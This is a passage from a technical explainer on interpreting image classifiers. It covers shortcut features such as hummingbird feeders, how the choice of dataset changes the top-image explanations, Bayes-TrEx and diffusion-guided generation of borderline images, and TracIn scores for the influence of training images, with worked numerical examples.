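To test the candidates, Neuhaus and colleagues selected new images instead of editing old ones, because masking an object can leave its outline behind or cover much of the picture. They sorted the 9 million photographs in OpenImages, another public collection, by the same contributions, and added Flickr images where OpenImages had too few. They kept photographs that showed the feature but not the object. The robust network and three ordinary ones classified feeders without birds as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars, and eucalyptus leaves as koalas. Even some photographs of bees on a feeder were classified as hummingbirds, although ImageNet has a class for bees. Accuracy on the ordinary test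 set would not reveal most of these errors, because few test images show a feeder alone.

The researchers then collected 75 such photographs for each of 100 features to make a benchmark called Spurious ImageNet. They measure a classifier by its AUC, the chance that it gives a random test image of the class a higher probability for that class than it gives a random photograph with only the shortcut feature. A classifier that doesn't depend on the shortcut should score close to 1.

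| Network | Training images | ImageNet accuracy | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 57.4% | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| EVA-G | Other large datasets, then ImageNet | 89.8% | 0.919 |

ImageNet-21k is a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes, and some of these classes, such as bird feeders, are themselves shortcut features. Training on it first helped, but some classes remained strongly affected, such as "flagpole", where the shortcut is US flags. The benchmark contains only photographs that at least two of four chosen networks misclassified, so it is evidence that these failures exist and can be used to compare networks roughly, but it can't be used to estimate how often the failures happen in ordinary use.

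### Comparing the top of the list with the bottom

Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, sorted images by the activation of single neurons in a robust ResNet-50. For each class, people judged whether the five neurons that contributed most responded to the object or to something else. They judged 630 of the 5,000 class-neuron pairs spurious, across 357 classes. The results depend on what the images are sorted by. When Neuhaus and colleagues tried the five-neuron approach on "hummingbird", the neurons picked out very similar images and missed the feeder.

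Each image then gets a spuriosity score for its class:

$$\text{spuriosity}(x) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\frac{r_i(x) - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $S$ is the set of spurious neurons for the class, $r_i(x)$ is neuron $i$'s activation on image $x$, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of that activation over the class. An image of an otter in water scores high, while an image of an otter on land scores low.

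The researchers compared the accuracy of 89 models on the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked validation images in each class. All 89 did worse on the low-ranked images, by 10 to 30%. The low-ranked otters may also be smaller or in odder poses, so the water may not explain the whole difference. A retraining experiment strengthens the explanation. Retraining only the final layer on the 100 lowest-ranked training images per class reduced the difference by 10 to 20 percentage points and lowered overall accuracy by 1 to 3 points. Retraining on the same number of random images did not close the gap.

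In 15.7% of the classes, accuracy was lower when the spurious feature was present. For "car wheel", it was 54.2% lower on images with a lot of car body, presumably because the models classified these images as cars. Many such images show several objects and have a questionable label. Among the five classes with the strongest reversal, 80% of the high-ranked images contained objects from more than one class, compared with 8% of the low-ranked ones.

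Classes that were difficult for one model in this way tended to be difficult for others (average correlation 0.69), and the differences varied about three times as much between classes as between models. Wang and colleagues conclude that shortcut features depend far more on the training data than on the training method. That seems right as a tendency, but a correlation of 0.69 leaves about half of the variance unexplained. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) reports that two accurate classifiers for the same glasses-related task relied on different features, including quite distinct spurious ones. It adds that looking for shortcuts is less meaningful with a weak classifier, whose errors often come from confusing similar classes.

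*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) replaced the human judges with software and applied the idea to multimodal language models, which answer written questions about an image. GPT-4 suggests objects that often appear with the target, an object detector ranks photographs by each suggested object, and the model is asked whether the target is present in the highest- and lowest-ranked photographs. On 100 ImageNet classes, Qwen3.5 (February 2026) recognised the target in 97.0% of photographs with the accompanying object and 83.3% of those without it. On photographs without the target, it wrongly answered "yes" 18.8% of the time when the accompanying object was there and 1.9% when it was not.

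These figures use the suggestion with the largest effect in each class, so they describe a bad case rather than an average one. All five models in the study were small, and the largest current models may do better. The method also misses whatever the detector can't find, such as sunlight, which a person looking at a row of top images might notice.

Hosseini and colleagues' results also illustrate the risk of testing models on edited images. When they deleted the target from photographs by dropping the image patches that contained it, Qwen2-VL still reported the target in 35.3% of the images with the accompanying object, compared with 13.5% of real photographs that never contained the target. They suggest the rate was higher because the edited images were too unlike anything in the training data.

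### The top images depend on the collection

The classifier from the cow example gives different top images when run on other collections. In farm photographs, the top image is a cow in a meadow, with a logit difference of 4. In landscapes without animals, it is an empty meadow, with a logit difference of 1. In indoor photographs, it is a cow in a barn, with a logit difference of 0. Someone who saw only the farm photographs might conclude that the classifier detects cows on grass, someone who saw only the landscapes might conclude that it detects grass, and someone who saw only the indoor photographs might conclude that it detects cows.

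Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how misleading this can be in a language model. They looked for the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora questions were about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia described historical events with dates, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Across four collections of text, the researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

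Most of the lists looked convincing on their own. Two annotators both saw a pattern in 80% of the top-ten lists for neurons and in only 14% of random sets of sentences. But they also saw one in 82% of the lists for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by BERT placing similar sentences close together. The ten sentences furthest along any direction are likely to be neighbours, so they probably have something in common even if the direction doesn't encode it. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region, so the neighbours differ from one collection to the next.

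Image classifiers also place similar images close together, so we might expect the same effect in them, and there is some evidence for it. In ImageNet, the top images for the hummingbird component found by Neuhaus and colleagues showed feeders. In OpenImages, which has few photographs of hummingbird feeders, many of the top images showed red flowers. The network probably uses both features, since the image generated from grey also looked like red flowers, and the feeders have parts that imitate flowers. Searching only one of the datasets would have shown only part of what the component responds to.

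Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested this more systematically in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*. They explained a scene classifier with the same methods twice, each time using a different collection of images in which people had labelled the objects. With the ADE20k collection, the explanation for "hockey arena" listed a grandstand, a goal and an ice rink. With Pascal, it listed a plaything and a road. Of 123 neurons, 60 got very different labels from the two collections, including one labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. The collections contain very different things. For example, dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images.

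This is strong evidence that explanations can change with the collection, but it is less direct evidence about lists of confident images. The methods match a network's activity to object labels, so they can't return "ice rink" if the collection has no such label. A class score is also more constrained than a single neuron. If a collection contains plenty of cows, most of the top images for "cow" should show cows, but what else those images have in common varies with the collection.

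Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a collection similar to the training data, while Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend trying several. For finding shortcut features, several seems better, because a collection similar to the training data will also show cows on grass. Reporting the scores helps too, since a viewer who saw a logit difference of 1 could tell that the empty meadow is merely the best match among the landscapes. But the scores won't always make this clear. In BERT, the top-ten activations from different collections covered overlapping ranges in 38% of the comparisons, even though the sentences had little in common.

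## What if the dataset has too few borderline images or confident errors?

Sorting images by confidence finds the ones one wants to see only if the dataset contains them. Booth and colleagues searched the 10,000 MNIST test images for ones where their classifier assigned each of two digits a probability between 40% and 60%. They found 12, which covered 10 of the 45 possible pairs of digits. Fashion-MNIST had 162 such images, but they covered only 12 pairs of classes.

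Confident errors were also scarce. The classifier disagreed with the labels of 84 MNIST images with at least 85% confidence. The researchers relabelled all 84 by hand and judged that 60 had the wrong label, which left 24 real mistakes by the classifier. None of the confident errors on images labelled "2" was real.

The figure of 60 may be too high. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used a different network to flag the 100 MNIST test images most likely to be mislabelled, and showed each to five crowd workers. At least three workers agreed with the original label for 85 images, so only 15 counted as errors. The two lists may not contain the same images, but the 100 flagged images should include most of the clearest label errors. Even if all 84 confident errors were real, they would average less than one for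 each of the 90 ways to mistake one digit for another.

Classifiers make plenty of errors on ImageNet, but many of the images they misclassify have wrong labels. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled its 50,000 validation images and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and that a third of the images showed objects from several classes. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used the new labels to check classifiers' errors. One ResNet-50 misclassified a quarter of the images, and 28% of those had a wrong label. Of the images that all 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet labels got wrong, 61% had a wrong label, and only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object. Choosing the images that every model gets wrong, in the hope of finding the most serious errors, will therefore mostly turn up bad labels. Borderline images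 between two particular classes can also be scarce, since ImageNet's thousand classes form 499,500 pairs.

### Sampling images at a chosen confidence

Bayes-TrEx, the method Booth and colleagues proposed, generates the missing images. The user chooses a target confidence $\mathbf{p}$, such as 0.5 for "1" and 0.5 for "7", and a data distribution $p(x)$, which gives the probability of each image $x$. The distribution can come from a renderer, which draws a scene from a list of objects and positions, or from a generative model, which is a network trained to produce images like those in a dataset. The method then samples from the posterior, the distribution of images given that the classifier $f$ outputs the target:

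$$p(x \mid f(x) = \mathbf{p}) \propto p(x)\,p(f(x) = \mathbf{p} \mid x)$$

This keeps only images with the target confidence and favours the most probable among them.

A simpler approach is to take any photograph and adjust its pixels until the classifier outputs the target. This is easy because small, carefully chosen adjustments can greatly change a network's prediction. But the result usually contains a pattern of noise that would almost never occur in practice, so it reveals little about how the classifier behaves on ordinary images, and it also depends on the starting photograph. The factor $p(x)$ in the posterior is there to exclude such unlikely images.

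Hardly any images have exactly the target confidence, so a random search would almost never land on one, and it would have no indication of which way to move. Booth and colleagues therefore relax the condition. They add normally distributed noise to the classifier's output and ask for the noisy value $u$ to equal the target:

$$u_i \mid x \sim \mathcal{N}(f(x)_i, \sigma^2), \qquad u_i = p_i$$

With σ = 0.05, an image slightly off the target still has a reasonable chance of being selected. A smaller σ gives more exact results but makes sampling harder.

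The cow-and-dog classifier from the previous section shows how the two factors combine. Suppose the target is a cow probability of 0.5. With two classes, one probability is enough, and each image gets the weight $\exp(-(f(x)-0.5)^2/2\sigma^2)$. The image probabilities below are invented and are given relative to the probability of an image of a cow in a meadow.

| Image | Relative probability of the image | Cow probability | Weight | Product |
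|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow in a meadow | 1 | 0.98 | about 10⁻²⁰ | about 10⁻²⁰ |
| The same photograph with noise tuned to reach 0.50 | 10⁻³⁰ | 0.50 | 1 | 10⁻³⁰ |
| Cow on a bare beach | 0.01 | 0.50 | 1 | **0.01** |
| Cow on a beach with some dune grass | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.003 |

The photographs of cows on beaches are the only realistic candidates. The one with a cow on bare sand is about four times as likely to be chosen as the one with a cow near dune grass, although it is rarer.

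With many classes, matching every probability becomes unwieldy, so Booth and colleagues use shorter conditions for the two most useful cases. For images that the classifier confidently assigns to class $i$, the condition is

$$u \mid x \sim \mathcal{N}(f(x)_i, \sigma^2), \qquad u = 1$$

For images that are ambiguous between classes $i$ and $j$, there are two conditions:

$$u_1 \mid x \sim \mathcal{N}(|f(x)_i - f(x)_j|,\ \sigma_1^2), \qquad u_1 = 0$$

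$$u_2 \mid x \sim \mathcal{N}(\min(f(x)_i, f(x)_j) - \max_{k \neq i,j} f(x)_k,\ \sigma_2^2), \qquad u_2 = 0.5$$

The condition on $u_1$ makes the two probabilities equal, and the condition on $u_2$ keeps every other class near zero. Without the condition on $u_2$, an image with probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 would count as ambiguous between the first two classes.

The sampler searches over latent vectors rather than pixels. A latent vector $z$ is a short list of numbers, only five in the MNIST experiments, that a generative model $g$ turns into an image $x = g(z)$. The latent vectors have a simple known distribution. The sampler starts at a random $z$, proposes a small change, generates the new image, runs the classifier on it and computes the product from the table's last column. It moves to the new $z$ if the product is higher, and otherwise moves with a probability equal to the ratio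 of the new product to the old. It would accept a step from the bare beach to the dune grass about 27% of the time and always accept the reverse. For MNIST, the researchers used a variant that also follows gradients. A run of 2,000 samples took about 40 minutes on one graphics card.

*Sampling Prediction-Matching Examples in Neural Networks* (Booth, Shah and colleagues, 2020) described an earlier version that relaxed the target with a Dirichlet distribution instead of normal noise. One of its tests used drawings of a triangle on a rectangle, where a wide rectangle made a "house" and a narrow one a "rocket". The researchers had written the rules that generated the drawings, so they knew the true data distribution. Some of the sampled borderline drawings had proportions between those of a house and a rocket, as expected, but others had extreme proportions, such as a very low rectangle.

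### What the generated images showed

Bayes-TrEx found borderline images for 38 of the 45 pairs of MNIST digits, while the test set had them for 10 pairs. For Fashion-MNIST, it found them for 28 pairs of classes, while the test set had them for 12.

The target probabilities can also move from one class to the other in steps. When Booth and colleagues lowered the probability of "8" from 1 to 0 and raised that of "9" to match, the lower loop of the digit generally shrank into a stroke. Between "T-shirt" and "trousers", most samples had short sleeves at the top and two separate legs at the bottom. The legs were already visible at a T-shirt probability of 0.9. These sequences suggest which features matter but don't isolate them, because other properties of the image can change at the same time.

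Rendered scenes allow a cleaner test because they can be edited one object at a time. CLEVR is a dataset of computer-drawn scenes with cubes, spheres and cylinders. To find confident errors, the researchers removed the target class from the data distribution, so any confident prediction of that class had to be a mistake. In one scene of cubes and cylinders, the classifier was 97.1% confident that there was exactly one sphere. A heat map highlighted a small red cylinder, and when the researchers removed it, the confidence fell to 0.1%. The classifier was 93.5% confident that another scene contained one cube. Removing a shiny red cylinder lowered this to 29.0%, a larger drop than removing any other object caused.

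For MNIST, Booth and colleagues trained a generative model on nine of the ten digits and looked for generated images that the classifier confidently assigned to the missing digit. The classifier labelled some thin 8s as "1" and certain styles of 6 and 9 as "4". The researchers point out that a person might make the same mistakes, so some of these images may not be errors. On Fashion-MNIST, the classifier labelled chunky shoes as bags, which is more clearly an error.

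Another experiment compared two classifiers trained on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and tested on MNIST. One had also been adapted to MNIST using unlabelled images, which raised its accuracy from 61% to 71%. Booth and colleagues then generated images that each classifier classified with high confidence, and labelled ten per digit by hand. The adapted classifier was right on 72% of these images and the unadapted one on 80%. They concluded that adaptation had made the classifier more overconfident. With only 100 images per classifier, the 8-point difference has a standard error of about 6 points, so it could be due to chance. The mistakes are still worth seeing, because in the examples shown for the adapted classifier, every image it confidently called "1" was a 0.

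### Why sampling sometimes failed

Most of the borderline MNIST images came from a variational autoencoder (VAE), a generative model that learns to compress and reconstruct images, and tends to blur them. Booth and colleagues also tried a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is trained to generate images that a second network can't tell from real ones. The GAN's digits were sharper and more realistic, but the sampler rarely found ambiguous ones.

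Either the GAN was hard to sample from, or the classifier was rarely undecided about a sharp digit. To find out which, the researchers trained another classifier to split its probability evenly between each digit and the next, so that it gave a 0 equal chances of being "0" and "1". Sampling from the same GAN then succeeded for all ten pairs, so they concluded that the original classifier was the cause.

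The experiment shows that the GAN does not prevent sampling altogether. It doesn't show that the sampler could find a small group of borderline images, because nearly every ordinary digit was borderline for the new classifier. But the conclusion fits the test set, where only 12 of 10,000 real digits were borderline. The conclusion also suggests that many of the VAE's images were borderline because they were blurred, so a viewer could mistake a fault of the generator for a feature of the classifier.

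Booth and colleagues also mention that sampling works only in small latent spaces, and that nobody knows how much of the set of images with the target confidence a run has covered. They found no image that was ambiguous between 0 and 7, which may mean that none exists or that the search missed it. They decided when to stop partly by how much computation sampling required.

### What diffusion models have changed

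A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it in many small steps until an image remains. Its latent space can be far larger than those Bayes-TrEx used. For example, the Stable Diffusion model used in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) has a latent vector of 16,384 numbers. Diffusion models can also cover many subjects. *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) notes that GANs are often limited to one kind of image, such as faces, and typically require training a new model for each classifier.

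To get borderline images, one has to steer the generative model rather than just generate more images. In *Deceptive Diffusion* (2024), a classifier assigned 99.5% of the digits from an ordinary MNIST diffusion model to the intended class.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering and Manipulating Human Perceptual Variability*, do this with guidance. At each step, the diffusion model removes some noise, and a small correction then lowers a loss computed from the classifier's output:

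$$x_{t-1} = \text{denoise}(x_t) - \gamma\,\nabla_{x_t}\,\ell(f(x_t))$$

For images between "3" and "7", the loss $\ell$ is the cross-entropy with a target of 0.5 for each digit, which is $-\tfrac{1}{2}\log f_3 - \tfrac{1}{2}\log f_7$. It is 0.69 when the classifier is evenly split and 1.20 when the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. Another version steers two classifiers towards different digits, which gives images they confidently disagree about. The researchers then kept single-classifier images only if both target probabilities were above 0.4. The denoising keeps the images looking like handwriting. When Wei and colleagues used earlier methods without a diffusion model, people often couldn't recognise a digit, and their answers were nearly random.

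In the main experiment, 246 people identified the digits in 19,943 generated images, with about six answers per image. Wei and colleagues counted an image as a success if the two intended digits together got at least 80% of the answers and each got at least 10%. The success rate was above 35% for the pairs 1 and 7, 1 and 2, and 4 and 9, but below 3% for 1 and 8, 2 and 9, and 7 and 8. People largely agreed on one digit for about half of the images.

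One network's uncertainty about these images barely correlated with people's (a rank correlation of 0.08) until the researchers trained it on people's answers, which raised the correlation to 0.74. The correlation probably started low partly because the researchers had steered every image towards a particular level of confidence. Still, an image that is borderline for a classifier is often clear to people, like the cow on the bare beach.

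Wei and colleagues repeated the experiment with natural images in nine broad ImageNet classes and reported consistent results. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability on Facial Expressions* (2025) applies the same approach to faces.

Diffusion models have not solved the problem of wrong labels. Maryam and colleagues started from generated images that a classifier got right and changed their latent vectors until the prediction changed. Two people then judged each image. The table gives the share of misclassified images that both people still assigned to the original class, for the larger of two step sizes:

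| Generator | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, "teddy bear" | ImageNet, "pizza" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 36% of 99 | 10% of 39 | 64% of 14 | 60% of 25 |
| GAN | **44%** of 96 | 7% of 69 | 27% of 85 | 44% of 99 |
| Diffusion | 14% of 87 | **43%** of 87 | 53% of 87 | **86%** of 73 |

The diffusion model produced the most confirmed errors on the photographs but did worst on digits, possibly because it had learned mainly from colour images. (The VAE's 64% for teddy bears comes from only 14 images.) For all six combinations on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and for the GAN on both ImageNet classes, most of the apparent errors were unconfirmed. This is partly because the search stopped as soon as the prediction changed, so the images lay just across the border, where people may also be unsure. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) reports the same problem with older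 generators, with only 38% of recognisable generated house numbers keeping their original digit on average.

Steering also depends on the classifier giving sensible outputs for half-finished images. *Enhancing Diffusion Model Guidance through Calibration and Regularization* (2025) found that ordinary classifiers are often far too confident about them. For the most confident quarter of samples, the classifier's probability stayed near 1 for most of the process, which weakened the guidance. This is likely to be a particular problem when the target probability is 0.5.

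Later work steers generation towards rare images more deliberately. *Enhanced Low-Density Region Exploration in Classifier-Guided Diffusion Models* (2026) guides a diffusion model towards two classes at once, although it aims to generate unusual, high-quality images rather than explain the classifier. Neither this guidance nor Wei and colleagues' guarantees samples in the proportions that the Bayes-TrEx posterior would give. If eight of ten generated borderline cows stand on sand, the proportion on sand among all cows that are borderline for the classifier could still be different.

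## How does TracIn score the influence of a training image?

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) proposed TracIn to find which training images made a classifier behave as it does, which confident, borderline and generated images don't show. TracIn takes less computation than leave-one-out retraining because it needs only one ordinary training run. The idea is to measure how much each training step changes the loss on the image being explained, and to credit that change to the training image used in the step.

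### Dividing up the fall in loss

Suppose for now that each training step uses a single image. Step $t$ uses the image $z_t$ and changes the parameters from $w_t$ to $w_{t+1}$. The image being explained is $z'$, and its loss is $\ell(w, z')$. The idealised score of a training image $z$ is the total fall in this loss over all the steps that used $z$:

$$\text{TracInIdeal}(z, z') = \sum_{t:\, z_t = z} \big[\ell(w_t, z') - \ell(w_{t+1}, z')\big]$$

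A training image with a positive score is a proponent, and one with a negative score is an opponent. Garima and colleagues preferred these words to "helpful" and "harmful" because the image being explained may be mislabeled, in which case the training images that lower its loss aren't very helpful.

Here is an invented run of four steps, where the image being explained is a photograph of a cat:

| Step | Training image | Loss on the cat after the step | Fall in loss |
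|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.69 | – |
| 1 | Tabby | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| 2 | Terrier | 0.75 | −0.15 |
| 3 | Siamese | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | Tabby again | 0.45 | 0.05 |

The tabby scores 0.14, the Siamese 0.25 and the terrier −0.15. These add up to 0.24, which is also the difference between the first loss and the last. This holds for any run, because every step belongs to exactly one training image and all the losses in between cancel:

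$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{TracInIdeal}(z_i, z') = \ell(w_0, z') - \ell(w_T, z')$$

The scores divide up the difference in loss between the untrained network and the trained one. Leave-one-out retraining instead measures how the final loss changes when an image is removed from the training set. Without the tabby, the later steps would have started from different parameters, and the Siamese might have lowered the loss by more than 0.25, compensating for the tabby's absence. Garima and colleagues prefer to divide up the loss difference, partly because removing one of several near copies may change nothing even if the copies matter together.

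### From losses to gradients

The idealised score is impractical, because one would have to choose the image to explain before training starts and compute its loss after every step. The first simplification uses the fact that training steps are small. Over a small step, the loss changes almost linearly with the parameters. If $g_t(z)$ stands for the gradient of the loss on image $z$ at the parameters $w_t$, then

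$$\ell(w_{t+1}, z') \approx \ell(w_t, z') + g_t(z') \cdot (w_{t+1} - w_t)$$

Gradient descent steps against the training image's gradient, scaled by the learning rate $\eta_t$, so $w_{t+1} - w_t = -\eta_t\, g_t(z_t)$. Substituting this gives

$$\text{fall in loss at step } t \approx \eta_t\, g_t(z_t) \cdot g_t(z')$$

The dot product multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and adds up the results. It is positive when a step that lowers the loss on one image also lowers it on the other. Garima and colleagues add these terms over all the steps that used $z$ and call the total TracIn.

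In practice, each step uses a minibatch of $b$ images and follows their average gradient. There is no obvious way to divide the exact change in loss among the members of a minibatch. The approximate change is easy to divide, because a dot product with an average is the average of the dot products. Each image in the batch gets

$$\frac{1}{b}\, \eta_t\, g_t(z) \cdot g_t(z')$$

Many networks are trained with optimisers such as Adam, whose steps don't simply follow the current gradient. Garima and colleagues say one could redo the derivation for such optimisers, and they expect the practical version of the score to keep its form. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) says the idealised score has a strong theoretical motivation but unrealistically assumes plain gradient descent on one image at a time.

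The last simplification avoids replaying the run. The practical version, TracInCP, computes both gradients only at $k$ saved checkpoints, from steps $t_1, \dots, t_k$:

$$\text{TracInCP}(z, z') = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\, g_{t_i}(z) \cdot g_{t_i}(z')$$

This approximation assumes that training used every image exactly once between consecutive checkpoints, at a constant learning rate, and that the parameters at each use were those of the later checkpoint. It also drops the factor $1/b$, which is the same for all images. With widely spaced checkpoints, the scores no longer add up to the fall in loss, so it is safer to read them as a ranking.

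The formula can also be applied to an image $z$ that wasn't in the training set, in which case the score estimates the influence $z$ would have had if training had used it at each checkpoint. The formula doesn't include the order of the training images. Garima and colleagues consider this an improvement on the idealised score, because the order is different in every run. But the checkpoints depend on the order, so the score can still change with it. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on part of MNIST twice, and the only difference between the runs was that the first two images of a "1" swapped places. One of these images had a high TracIn score when it came early and a much lower one when it came later.

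### A typical cat, an odd cat and a dog

The gradient has one number for every parameter, so there may be millions for each image at each checkpoint. A common shortcut is to compute the gradient for only the last layer's weights, which also makes the score much easier to understand.

The last layer multiplies the representation $r$ by a table of weights to get the logits. The gradient at the logits is the error vector $e$, the predicted probabilities minus the target. To get the gradient for the weights, one multiplies every number in $e$ by every number in $r$. When two such tables are multiplied entry by entry and added up, the sum splits into two factors, so at each checkpoint the score is

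$$\eta\,(e \cdot e')\,(r \cdot r')$$

The first factor depends on how wrong the classifier is about each image and on whether the errors point the same way. The second measures how similarly the network encodes the two images. With 1,000 classes and 2,048 numbers in the representation, computing both factors takes about 3,000 multiplications, compared with two million for the full table.

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a cat probabilities of 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog", so the error vector is (−0.3, 0.3). The learning rate is 0.1, and every representation has length 4, so the dot product of two identical representations is 16. The training images are A, a typical cat; B, an odd cat that the classifier misclassifies as a dog; and C, a dog.

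| Training image | Probabilities (cat, dog) | Error vector | Product of errors | Product of representations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, typical cat | 0.95, 0.05 | (−0.05, 0.05) | 0.03 | 12 | 0.036 |
| B, odd cat | 0.10, 0.90 | (−0.90, 0.90) | 0.54 | 4 | **0.216** |
| C, dog | 0.40, 0.60 | (0.40, −0.40) | −0.24 | 8 | **−0.192** |

B scores six times as high as A despite being the least similar of the three to the cat being explained. The classifier already gets A almost exactly right, so a training step on A hardly changes the classifier. B's large error affects its score for every prediction, which is why odd images can keep appearing as explanations.

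In an example this small, we can easily check the approximation by taking the step for each image separately and recomputing the probabilities. The step on A lowers the loss by 0.035, the step on B lowers it by 0.167, and the step on C raises it by 0.238. All three scores have the right sign, and A's is very close to the actual change. But the scores make B's effect look larger than C's, though it is smaller, because the steps on these two images are too big for the loss to change linearly.

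The formula also shows which parts of a list of proponents are informative. In many networks, including ResNet-50, the numbers in the representation are never negative, so the second factor can't be negative and the errors determine the sign of the score. The product of the errors is never negative for two images with the same label, so in these networks a last-layer score can't make a cat an opponent of another cat. Captum, a software library for interpreting neural networks, demonstrates TracIn on CIFAR-10 with a cat whose proponents were all cats and whose opponents were other animals that looked somewhat like cats. The labels in such a result come largely from the formula and would look much the same if the network had learned poor features, so the informative part is which cats and which other animals rank highest.

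With more than two classes, an image with a different label can be a proponent. Two of the method's authors, Liu and Pruthi (2021), in *TracIn*, give the example of a photograph that shows a zucchini with a seatbelt. Other zucchinis were proponents and seatbelts were opponents. But one image labelled "sunglasses" was also a proponent, and it had a seatbelt in it. With invented numbers, the formula accounts for this:

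| Image | Probabilities (zucchini, seatbelt, sunglasses) | Error vector | Product with the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zucchini with a seatbelt | 0.30, 0.60, 0.10 | (−0.70, 0.60, 0.10) | – |
| Sunglasses with a seatbelt | 0.05, 0.60, 0.35 | (0.05, 0.60, −0.65) | 0.26 |
| Seatbelt | 0.10, 0.80, 0.10 | (0.10, −0.20, 0.10) | −0.18 |

The classifier gives "seatbelt" too much probability on both of the first two images, and a training step that lowers that probability on one also lowers it on the other. Proponents like the sunglasses image are worth looking for because their label can't explain why they are proponents, but something visible in the picture might.

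The score also depends on the label used for the image being explained. If the classifier gets that image wrong, the proponents for the correct label are the training images that pushed it towards the right answer. To find out where the wrong answer came from, one can look at the opponents or compute the scores for the predicted class. For images without a label, Liu and Pruthi suggest using the gradient of the prediction score instead of the gradient of the loss.

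### Which checkpoints?

The choice of checkpoints can change the ranking. Suppose the developers of the cat-and-dog classifier also saved an earlier checkpoint, at which the classifier gave "cat" a probability of 0.5 for the cat being explained, 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.5 for C. For simplicity, the representations and learning rate are the same as before.

| Training image | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint | Sum |
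|---|---|---|---|
| A, typical cat | 0.480 | 0.036 | **0.516** |
| B, odd cat | 0.280 | 0.216 | 0.496 |
| C, dog | −0.400 | −0.192 | −0.592 |

At the earlier checkpoint, the classifier could still learn from typical cats, and A's total score is slightly higher than B's. With only the later checkpoint, the odd cat would appear to be the most influential.

Garima and colleagues advise choosing checkpoints from the part of training where the loss falls steadily, with more of them where it falls faster. The loss fluctuates at the start of training, and after training has converged the gradients are tiny and add little to the score. On MNIST, they compared TracInCP with the scores computed at every training step. A single checkpoint from the middle of training matched those scores better than the last checkpoint did, and adding checkpoints improved the match. Captum recommends at least five checkpoints.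 Weighting the checkpoints by learning rate seems to matter less, since equal weights produced similar results on CIFAR-10.

On CIFAR-10, the choice of checkpoint also affected which classes appeared near the top of the ranking. Garima and colleagues gave some training images wrong labels and looked at which of these ranked highest. The list contained more deer and frogs at the 30th checkpoint and more trucks at the 150th. The researchers think this is because the network learns different classes at different times. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists reliance on a few selected checkpoints as a possible source of error.

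### Searching a million images

To explain one photograph, TracInCP has to compare its gradient with the gradient of every training image. Random projection speeds this up by storing a short list of $d$ numbers, $G\,g_t(z)$, in place of each full gradient $g_t(z)$. Here $G$ is a random matrix with $d$ rows and one column for each parameter. If the entries of $G$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance $1/d$, the dot product of two short lists equals that of the full gradients on average. A larger $d$ makes each estimate less noisy. With $d$ = 1,472, the size Garima and colleagues used for ImageNet, an ordinary projection of this kind gets the cosine between two unrelated gradients wrong by about 0.03. An error of this size would hardly affect a strong proponent but could easily reorder weak ones.

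The lists for all the checkpoints can be joined end to end and stored in a nearest-neighbour index. In Captum's tutorial, scoring all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images against four test images took 1.11 minutes with last-layer gradients. Building the index took 4.98 minutes, after which the same search took 0.01 minutes. The indexed search didn't return the same proponents and opponents as the direct one, but the tutorial describes its results as still reasonable.

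### Castles, French bulldogs and broccoli

Garima and colleagues applied TracIn to a ResNet-50 that had reached 73% accuracy after training on the 1.28 million images of ImageNet. They used the last layer and three checkpoints, taken after 30, 60 and 90 passes through the data. For each of five photographs, they showed three proponents and three opponents.

Before choosing these, they removed every training image that the model misclassified. Such images have large gradients, so they are strong proponents or opponents for many different predictions and do little to explain any one of them. In the example with the cats, this would remove B and leave A as the top proponent. The filter makes the lists easier to interpret, but the images shown have the highest scores only among those the model classified correctly.

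The proponents mostly had the same label as the photograph being explained, as the formula would lead one to expect. The opponents were more varied:

| Photograph | Opponents |
|---|---|
| Church | Castles |
| Boston bull | French bulldogs |
| Wheel | Loupes and spotlights |
| Chameleon | An agama (another lizard), broccoli and jackfruit |

The fifth photograph was a microphone that the model classified as a band-aid. Its top proponents were microphones of a different style, and Garima and colleagues suggest that adding training images more like this one might correct the error. (This is a suggestion and not a result.)

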